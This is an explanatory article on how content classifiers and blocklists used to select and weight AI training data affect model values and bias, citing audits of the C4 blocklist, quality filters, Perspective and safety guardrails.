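# How content classifiers shape the values of AI models

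## What content classifiers do in training

A language model learns by predicting text, so the text its developers choose shapes what it can do and how it behaves. Web crawls contain far more text than anyone could read, so developers leave most of the choosing to content classifiers, programs that score or label text by topic, toxicity, quality or stance. They range from simple blocklists, which flag any text containing a listed word, to language models that follow written instructions. Developers can then delete the flagged text, give it more or less weight, or use it in a different part of training.

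Most such choices are meant to make the model more capable or safer. Whether they also change the model's values, intentionally or not, depends a good deal on how developers build the classifier and where in training they use it.

### The stages of training

Few developers publish their whole training sequence. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, did so for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the amount of text used at each stage. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about three quarters of them from web pages. Midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, much of it mathematics, code and question-and-answer material. The model then learns to handle long inputs by training on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, rich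 in long documents. "Midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training.

Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model produces. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers sampled for the same prompt. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days of training for the larger Olmo 3 model.

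Developers use classifiers throughout training. The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion web documents. Rules and simple classifiers, including a blocklist of spam and adult sites and a language detector that kept only English, cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Two more classifiers sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics, including "Politics" and "Adult Content", and into 20 quality tiers within each topic, which gave the team 480 bins to sample in any proportion. More than a fifth of the midtraining text came from the higher-quality part of the crawl. Post-training uses fewer texts, which are closer to what users will see, and its classifiers typically sort questions and model answers instead of web pages.

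### Building a classifier

To build a content classifier, a developer has to define the target, collect labelled examples, train a scorer and set a threshold, the score above which a text counts as flagged. Classifier-based quality filtering, now a standard step in pretraining, shows how much each of these choices affects the outcome. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the method in detail.

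The developer defines "quality" by choosing a small reference set of trusted text to contrast with the ordinary web crawl. One popular reference set comes from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The training data contains equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the crawl, labelled by source. An embedding model turns each document into a list of 384 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. A logistic regression, which is a very simple classifier, learns to use these lists to distinguish the two sources. It gives each document a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the document came from the reference set. The developer then scores the crawl and keeps the highest-scoring fraction, such as the top tenth.

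For an ideal classifier the score of a document x is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x)),

where p_ref and p_crawl are the probabilities of such a document in the reference set and in the crawl. A document therefore ranks high if it is common in the reference set and also rare in the crawl. The second condition has an odd consequence. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models (350 million parameters) on stricter and stricter selections, and their accuracy on a school science quiz generally rose. Their ability to predict the reference text itself often got worse past a certain point. With two of the reference sets, strict selection left the models worse at it than no filtering at all. So the filter works largely by throwing out what is typical of the crawl, and the text it keeps need not look much like the text the developer pointed to. "Quality" here is a contrast between two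 piles of documents, and whoever picks the piles decides what it means.

Other developers get their labels from a language model. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, a large model rated pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller one, which needs little enough compute to run over a whole crawl, learned to copy the ratings. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a third model rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Average scores rose on all three classifiers they tried, and roughly 5% to 7% of pages crossed the usual threshold of 3 on style alone. Some of the error comes from the language model's ratings. Human raters scored 100 pages 0.77 points lower than the language model did, but these were pages whose scores had changed most after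 rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also warn that outsiders with an agenda could restyle their text to get it past such a filter.

Toxicity classifiers follow the same steps with different labels. For Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) started from texts that annotators had scored for five kinds of harm, such as religious bias and violence. They counted any score above zero as toxic, trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages, and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. Because that percentage is fixed, they removed the same share of Polish documents as English ones, regardless of how much abuse either set contained.

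### Error rates and base rates

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it miss fewer harmful texts (false negatives) but flag more harmless ones (false positives). Engineers track this tradeoff using recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, and precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the harmful text is. Suppose that 1% of documents are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. In a set of 100,000 documents, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the flagged documents are harmful. Deleting everything flagged cuts the harmful share of the remaining documents from 1% to about 0.1%, but it also removes the 4,950 harmless documents, and the classifier's errors determine which ones those are.

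A developer can easily miss this, because classifiers tend to look better in testing than in use. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained and validated their toxicity classifiers on sets that were half toxic and half not, which is a sensible way to learn from scarce examples. On such a set, the hypothetical classifier above would have a precision of about 95%.

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator in 2022. The company wrote a specification of these images, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, had people label more of the difficult cases, and set the threshold to favour recall. OpenAI reasoned that a model can learn more later, but making it forget is hard. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

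In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of small models without damaging their knowledge of biology. Flagging single tokens removed as much medical knowledge as flagging whole documents and preserved more of the biology. In one variant, loss masking, the flagged tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. They also found that a poor classifier can still be effective if the developer lowers the threshold for flagging and trains with enough computing power, though the lower threshold causes the classifier to flag more harmless text.

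### Filtering, weighting and routing

Filtering deletes flagged text, which changes the mix of what remains. A group's keep rate is the share of texts about it that survive a filter. Filtering multiplies the ratio of one group's texts to another's by the ratio of their keep rates. Suppose a corpus is split evenly between texts about two groups, and a filter keeps 90% of one group's texts and 70% of the other's. The ratio goes from 1 to 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so the split becomes about 56 to 44. The effect compounds, and a second filter with the same keep rates would make the split about 62 to 38. Audits of identity terms check web text for such differences in keep rates.

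OpenAI found that its filters against violence and sex cut the frequency of the word "woman" in image captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. Those cuts would turn an even mix of the two words into about 48% "woman" and 52% "man". When OpenAI compared models trained with and without the filters, the prompt "a ceo" gave mostly men in the unfiltered model and almost exclusively men in the filtered one. A single prompt in an image model proves little about text, but the result suggests that gaps in particular kinds of picture can be larger than a count over all captions shows. OpenAI guessed that the data show women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

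The company's repair was weighting, which keeps a text or image in the data and changes how much it counts. OpenAI drew equal samples from the unfiltered and the filtered data and trained a second classifier to guess which set an image came from. If that classifier puts the probability of "unfiltered" at q, the image gets the weight

w = q / (1 − q).

Let u and f be how common that kind of image is in the unfiltered and filtered sets. With equal samples from the two sets, q = u/(u + f), so q/(1 − q) = u/f, which is the correction needed. At q = 0.8, the image is four times as common in the unfiltered data and gets a weight of 4.

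In OpenAI's toy example, half the photos show cats and half show dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, leaving two thirds cats and one third dogs. Here q is 0.6 for dogs and about 0.43 for cats, which gives weights of 1.5 and 0.75. Each remaining dog then counts twice as much as a cat, which restores the even mix. On the real data, weighting brought "woman" and "man" to within about 1% of their original frequencies.

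The method has limits. The second classifier must be fairly crude, because a very accurate one would learn the filter's own rule, score every remaining image as equally typical of the original data, and so correct nothing. Reweighting also can't restore a kind of text that the filter removed completely. For the next version, OpenAI loosened the filters themselves. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

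Developers can also use weighting to move a mix away from the original deliberately. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the developer drops the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic's documents and repeats the top 5% seven times. Repeating or adding text in this way is called upsampling. To set the balance between topics, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures and looked for the mixture predicted to score best in mathematics, code and question answering. The result had a much larger share of science and software, and so a smaller share of other topics. Such scores don't measure whether the model's opinions also changed. The classifier scores used for weighting are also not always accurate. The French-English project described in *Gaperon* (2025) used one quality classifier for both filtering and weighting, and its F1, an average of precision and recall, was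 about 75%.

Routing sends flagged text to a different stage, label or part of the model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used it in the post-training of Apertus. A language model separated ideologically controversial prompts from the rest. A general-purpose scoring model set the reward for answers to ordinary prompts. For controversial prompts, the sorting model rated the answers from 1 to 9 for agreement with the Swiss AI Charter, eleven principles that the team wrote with Swiss constitutional values in mind and then tested in a survey of 163 residents. When a prompt is sorted wrongly, its answers are scored by the wrong method. The sorting matched 800 human labels 73% of the time, but pairs of human labellers agreed with each other only 66% of the time, so much of the error may come from an unclear category rather than from the classifier.

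People call classifiers a dual-use technology because they can be used to protect users or manipulate them. A developer could replace the Charter with a party programme, or the toxicity labels with labels for dissent, without needing any new tools.

### What "values" means and how researchers measure it

Here, "values" means measurable tendencies in a model's output: what it chooses when two goods conflict, which opinions it favors after training on a particular mix of them, and which requests it refuses. The term doesn't imply that the model holds convictions.

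The easiest way to measure a model's values is with questionnaires and opinion surveys written for people. A researcher gives the model each question with the permitted answers, then compares its choices with those of some human group. Often the testing software simply selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model write a reply. Hernández-Cano and colleagues scored their pretraining benchmarks using such probabilities because they show small changes before a half-trained model can answer properly. This sensitivity is useful for comparing two sets of training data.

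The multiple-choice format is a weak stand-in for behaviour, though. The model cannot decline, add a qualification or propose something else, and picking option B is very different from advising a worried user. The results also depend on the method. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put World Values Survey questions to models in three languages and found that the usual procedure can make a model look more or less similar to a human population than it is, depending on the exact set-up.

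Models rank values differently when something is at stake than when they answer abstract questions. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares ten models' answers to a standard psychological questionnaire, which ranks ten basic values such as power, tradition and benevolence, with their choices in concrete conflicts. On average, 7.8 of the ten models shifted in the same direction on a given value, compared with about 6.2 expected by chance. The agreement was uneven, with all ten shifting the same way on tradition and benevolence but splitting five to five on achievement and security. Broad, abstract ideals tended to rank lower in the conflicts than on the questionnaire, while personal and practical ones ranked higher.

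Scenario tests may also not be sensitive enough to detect a modest effect of training data. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models from different countries and companies made almost identical choices across a large set of everyday dilemmas. The models may really agree, or the test may fail to pick up their differences. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) raises a related problem with earlier tests, which is that their prompts name the value at issue and offer fixed options, so the results are weak evidence of how models behave in open-ended dialogue.

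The gap between a model's answers about itself and its behavior grows once the model acts through software tools instead of answering questions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody should assume an AI agent's answers match its behavior without evidence, partly because people's answers and behavior often differ. The comparison with people is a reason for caution, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the gap's size. Counting refusals, or reading what a model writes and does in an open-ended task, gets closer to measuring behavior, but the result still depends on which situations the tester thought to set up.

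## Blocklists and filters that remove some groups more than others

Most of the evidence that filters treat groups differently comes from comparing a body of text before and after filtering, which is much easier than measuring what a filter does to a model. The earliest well-documented case involves a word list.

### The C4 blocklist

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of English web text that Google researchers built to train their T5 language models. They started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and dropped fragments, very short pages and pages that a language detector did not recognise as English. They also deleted every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which includes slurs but also the word "sex". The list's makers had only wanted to keep a search engine from suggesting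 such words.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million pages, about 8%, but 21% of the tokens. Removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, presumably in part because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Many of the removed pages were not pornographic. Dodge and colleagues sorted a random 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters of similar vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

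"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" tested whether the blocklist used to build the C4 dataset removed pages mentioning certain groups more often than chance would predict. It covered 22 identity terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and words for sexual orientation had the strongest link with removal. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were inoffensive or not sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were therefore ones that the list's users wanted to exclude, but the list also kept many ordinary pages about gay people's lives out of the data used to train models on C4.

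The gaps between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues labelled the dialect of pages with a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, matched by location to US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English, 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned English. It therefore kept 58% of the African American English pages and 93.8% of the white-aligned English pages, which reduced the ratio of African American to white-aligned pages by about 38%.

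These labels are often wrong. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English, all with some training in linguistics, checked about a thousand C4 pages that the same classifier had labelled as their dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages labelled with 50% to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those labelled with more than 90% confidence. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to pages whose vocabulary resembles that of African American tweets, and many of those pages are not written in the dialect.

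Deas and colleagues ran a separate program that searches for 17 grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". All of them became rarer after the blocklist was applied, which gives some support to the original finding because grammar is harder to confuse with a list of rappers. Some constructions declined much more than others, so the blocklist changed which kind of African American English remained, as well as how much.

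The classifier identified the dialect in 0.11% of pages before the blocklist was applied and 0.07% after, so the blocklist doesn't explain most of the dialect's rarity. Across the 12 corpora that Deas and colleagues examined, its share ranged from 0.18% in a lightly filtered crawl to 0.007%, and it was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the educational collection. These corpora draw on different sources, so filtering explains only some of the range.

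Newer filters have the same problem. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of them, all using trained models to judge language, toxicity or quality, on equal numbers of web texts in African American and white mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American English texts lower average scores. These averages show which dialect the errors tend to disfavor, but not how many pages a developer would lose at a given threshold. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so filters that favor formal writing don't always score the dialect lower.

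Keeping more of these pages wouldn't necessarily represent speakers of the dialect well. The three speakers judged that 51% of the C4 pages in which they found features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts imitating the style. Pages that passed the blocklist contained fewer stereotypes than pages in the unfiltered version, though the three speakers agreed little on what counted as a stereotype.

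### Quality filters

A quality filter scores text by its resemblance to a reference set, so it can favour a group even if it contains no words about that group. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, using Wikipedia, books and popular web articles as the reference set. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they share a genre, and census data can be used to compare the schools' neighbourhoods.

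School newspapers from richer, more urban and more educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small. A school's average score rose by one point for every 14 percentage points more urban residents, 17 percentage points more college graduates or doubling of home values. Combined, these figures imply that a school in an entirely urban county, with 34 percentage points more graduates nearby and homes worth four times as much, would score about 11 points above a school in an entirely rural county. All the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

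The topic students wrote about affected scores far more. Compared with pieces about food, opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and pieces about sports scored 25 points higher. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. Gururangan and colleagues did not control for topic when they compared schools, so urban schools' higher scores may come partly from the topics their students chose.

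The scores also had little relation to other measures of quality. News outlets with poor records for accuracy got about the same range of scores as reliable ones. In a set of 12,100 essays from an English language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Essays about advertising scored highest. A developer who used this filter would get more text about politics and products, but the news would be no more accurate.

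In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea on 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page. From these pages they extracted each site's topic, location and, for individuals, occupation. They left out race and gender, which few people state on such pages and a program would often guess wrongly. They then ran six quality filters and four language detectors on a random page from each site.

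Using the GPT-3-style filter to drop the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages would remove 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors. Using it to select only the top 10% would keep 38% of the pages by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on most of the quality filters. Individuals scored higher than companies on all ten filters, partly because organisations run most of the web shops, whose pages are short and repetitive. Lucy and colleagues had expected companies to score higher because they have professional editors. Topic generally affected quality scores more than the author's location or type did.

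Location mattered more for the language detectors. One detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to East Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. All four detectors gave Asian sites the lowest scores, even among pages on the same topic. Some of these pages mix English with another language, while others are entirely in English but contain names of people, places or products that the detector counts as foreign. A developer who filters for English will therefore also filter by region, perhaps without intending to.

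### How filters compare on the same text

Audits of single filters are hard to combine, because each uses different text and defines groups differently. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on the same samples of Common Crawl from August 2024. They counted mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database that often gives a person's gender and place of birth. The counts include only people notable enough to have an entry.

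The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of any group's mentions, but two of them removed women's mentions at no less than twice the rate of men's. Two quality filters removed far more text, and they removed a larger share of men's mentions than of women's. The filter modelled on popular web articles removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women.

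The quality filter changes women's share of mentions more than the blocklist does. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. By the published removal rates, the blocklist alone would lower that to about 21.2%, and the quality filter alone would raise it to about 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harm makes women scarcer in training data, and their numbers support this. But a developer who also filters for quality, which is now standard, could end up with a larger share of mentions of women than the crawl had. Stranisci and Hardmeier give the quality filters little weight because those filters are poor at removing harmful text. For example, the popular-articles filter discarded 45% of all the text but left 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged.

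The subject matter of the pages also explains some of the gender gap. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it was not among the five most common occupations for Western women overall. For Western men, the five most common occupations were the same among the removed mentions as overall. A developer might reasonably want to remove those pages, but doing so would still leave a corpus with relatively fewer mentions of women.

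The harm filters also flagged different sentences as harmful. Of the sentences flagged by the toxicity classifier built for Dolma, an open training corpus, only 36% were also flagged by a profanity detector used for another well-known corpus. Outsiders can compare filters only when developers publish them. In a survey of 55 papers and technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent ones tend to describe filtering in a few general phrases, with no code or word lists.

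### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended this work to transgender people, more world regions and guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They took about 103,000 English pages from the same Common Crawl snapshot and extracted sentences that mention a gender or a place of origin.

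They tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails. Two of the filters, the C4 blocklist and HateBase, are word lists, and HateBase focuses on racial and misogynist slurs. The other two were the Dolma toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which was released with a safety benchmark.

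This table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning each group that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| HateBase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
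| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The C4 blocklist and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, and mentions of women about 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. Their numbers support this for the guardrails but for only one of the four filters, the C4 blocklist. The HateBase filter flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, because its slurs mostly target other groups. Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people no more often than mentions of men.

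These rates are not removal rates for ordinary web text, where the same blocklist removed only about 2% to 4% of mentions. Stranisci and colleagues calculated them on 72,659 sentences that, by their account, at least one filter had already flagged. (That description can't be quite right, since the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%.)

Selecting sentences in this way can reverse a comparison. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. For group A, 100 sentences enter the flagged set and the blocklist removes 50. For group B, 20 enter and the blocklist removes 15. The blocklist then removes a larger share of the flagged sentences about B (75%, compared with 50% for A) but a smaller share of all sentences about B (1.5%, compared with 5% for A). Nothing suggests that this happened to transgender mentions, but the published rates aren't enough to rule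 it out.

Differences in topic could also explain the gaps. The blocklist consists largely of sexual vocabulary, and pornographic and escort sites mention women, and perhaps transgender people, more than most sites do. The audit did not compare sentences on the same subject. If those sites account for the gaps, the filter is removing what its designers intended, although it still changes the mix of text about each group.

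The regional results are more extreme. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. Llama Guard flagged only 6.5% of sentences mentioning Western Europe, against 26.2% for its comparison group of other regions. Qwen3Guard, which comes from a Chinese company, flagged 82.7% of sentences mentioning East Asia, well above its average, so a guardrail doesn't necessarily flag its developer's home region less.

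A rate of 99% on a list of sexual words suggests that many of the sentences came from a few similar pages rather than from ordinary writing about Central America. The audit doesn't report how many sites the sentences came from, and its confidence intervals assume that every sentence is independent. Some samples were also small. Only 9,975 sentences mentioned any region, the minimum for inclusion was 50, and the percentages for Eastern Europe are consistent with a sample of 63.

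### Agreement between systems and with people

Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, at 0.60. Llama Guard agreed with them only about half as well, perhaps because Meta based the categories on its own usage policy, which includes privacy and intellectual property.

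The C4 blocklist agreed with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard at a kappa of about 0.50, higher than Llama Guard's agreement with either. The kappas alone don't show whether this is because these guardrails, each with about eight billion parameters, react to much the same words as a simple list, or because sexual words are a decent guide to sexual content, which the guardrails are supposed to catch.

The guardrails also labeled as unsafe between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. More than two thirds of those that Llama Guard labeled unsafe concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the four filters covers. A corpus that has passed one of these filters is therefore "safe" only in the sense that the filter's makers intended.

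Two undergraduate linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They could also explain what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information, such as how to examine a wart. The next most common was that removing it would lose a political viewpoint.

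The share of harmless text among everything filters remove may be lower than 88.5%, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, where any one system is most likely to be wrong. Framing the question as a tradeoff may also have made the students more reluctant to remove things. They wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because deleting it would make sex workers less visible, but to remove one for webcam performers because it objectified them. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46. Stranisci and colleagues call the exercise a first pass and say that two people can't represent how judgments vary between cultures.

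### From skewed data to a skewed model

None of these audits trained a model on the filtered text, so they can't show that a skew in the data changes what a model produces. OpenAI's "a ceo" test for DALL·E 2 offered evidence of this effect for images. OpenAI compared two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, trained with identical settings, and only the copy trained on filtered data drew almost exclusively men.

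The company first noticed the skew in the pictures, then looked for its cause in the data. Its filters had examined only the images, so it could use the captions as a separate check. The frequency of "woman" in the captions had dropped by 14%, compared with 6% for "man", which confirmed the skew.

OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered copy with its corrective weights. On the prompts where staff had seen the bias, the copy's pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered copy. The company published no counts of the pictures, so the repair was measured only in the captions. The repair also aimed only to undo the bias the filters had added, and the unfiltered copy already drew mostly men.

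DALL·E 3 had the opposite imbalance. By default, it tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, and OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite vague requests to describe more varied people. OpenAI had loosened its filters by then, but it had also changed much else about the system, so the filters may not be the reason.

The closest test for text predates OpenAI's account. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One learned from C4, and the other three learned from versions of C4 without the pages that scored above a toxicity threshold on Perspective, a widely used classifier. The strictest version kept only 22% of the pages. The blocklist had already filtered C4, so any differences between the models are in addition to the blocklist's effects.

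Welbl and colleagues measured each model's loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, on Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering worsened predictions for both, but more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans. The unfiltered model was already much worse at predicting tweets in African American English than white-aligned tweets, and filtering widened the gap.

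In both cases a skewed filter led to a skewed model, but OpenAI saw a change in whom the model drew, while Welbl and colleagues saw a change in how well the model predicted certain kinds of text. A model can be bad at predicting sentences about actresses without being more negative about women or writing about them less often. Welbl and colleagues also warn that a small gap in loss doesn't rule out a large bias in what a model writes.

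They did not test whether weighting would close the gaps, and neither did the later audits of text filters. In 2026, Stranisci and Hardmeier still left for future work the link between particular filters and the language of models trained on the filtered text.

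## Perspective, a toxicity classifier that became a standard

Perspective API is a free service that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse and misinformation, launched it in 2017 to help people moderate comment sections. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said that AI developers including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had since used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Much of what researchers know about bias in toxicity filters comes from studying Perspective and the comments used to train it.

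### From a definition to a score

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make you leave a discussion". Whether a comment fits this definition depends on how readers react, so Jigsaw pays people to label comments "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" or "not toxic". The raters see only the text, not who wrote it or to whom. A classifier then learns to predict their labels. According to *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), Jigsaw trains a large multilingual model and then trains smaller networks, one per language, to copy it.

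The score, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely a reader is to call the text toxic. Welbl and colleagues point out that a text scoring 0.7 isn't necessarily nastier than one scoring 0.5, because the score measures the classifier's confidence. A crude but friendly joke could therefore score higher than a racist remark that raters disagree about.

Developers typically grade a language model for toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model writes 25 continuations of each opening, and Perspective scores them all. One common measure is the share of openings with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5.

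### Identity terms

Jigsaw's own researchers documented an early problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). A model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Slides published by Data Council list scores of 0.82 for a sentence announcing a gay and lesbian film festival and 0.46 for a plain definition of a Muslim.

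This could happen even if the raters made no mistakes. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test sample were toxic, so by these figures roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A classifier trained on few harmless uses of a word can reduce its errors by treating the word itself as a sign of abuse.

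Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, most of which use such words harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. They tested the classifier by putting about 50 identity terms into toxic and harmless template sentences, to make 77,000 examples. They then added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The extra passages reduced this total by 29%, while adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages slightly increased it. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

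The repair took little effort, but most of the unevenness remained. Template sentences are also much simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) later introduced a large test set of real comments, labeled with the identities they mention.

### Dialect

Adding harmless examples helps less if the labels are wrong. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two widely used sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the same Twitter-based classifier that Dodge and colleagues later used on C4. The classifier trained on the first set, about 25,000 tweets, misclassified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. With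 the second set, about 100,000 tweets, the false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5% respectively.

The 46.3% figure comes from a classifier that had few harmless tweets to learn from. The tweets in the first set were found by searching for terms from a hate speech database, and 77% of them are labeled "offensive". But the false positive rates are calculated as if the crowdworkers' labels were correct. If a worker and the classifier both called a friendly tweet offensive, that doesn't count as an error, so the true rates could be higher.

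Sap and colleagues then ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had reported their own race, to avoid relying on the dialect estimates. On average, it gave tweets by African American authors a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors. Reading this gap as bias assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports a similar bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets.

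Perspective had the same weakness in some cases. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which is inoffensive in African American English, a toxicity score of 95%, and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. Across the larger labelled set, where swearing and slurs were common, its scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the estimated probability that the text was in African American English. In a much broader sample of everyday tweets, the correlation was only 0.06.

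Sap and colleagues collected new labels for 1,351 tweets to test whether more information would change raters' judgments. Without extra information, raters said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. That fell to 33.1% when raters were told the dialect and to 30.1% when they were told the author's likely race. Raters were also told that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so part of the drop may come from raters following that guidance.

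### The raters' own beliefs

Raters' politics also matter. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, a setup closer to how developers collect labels.

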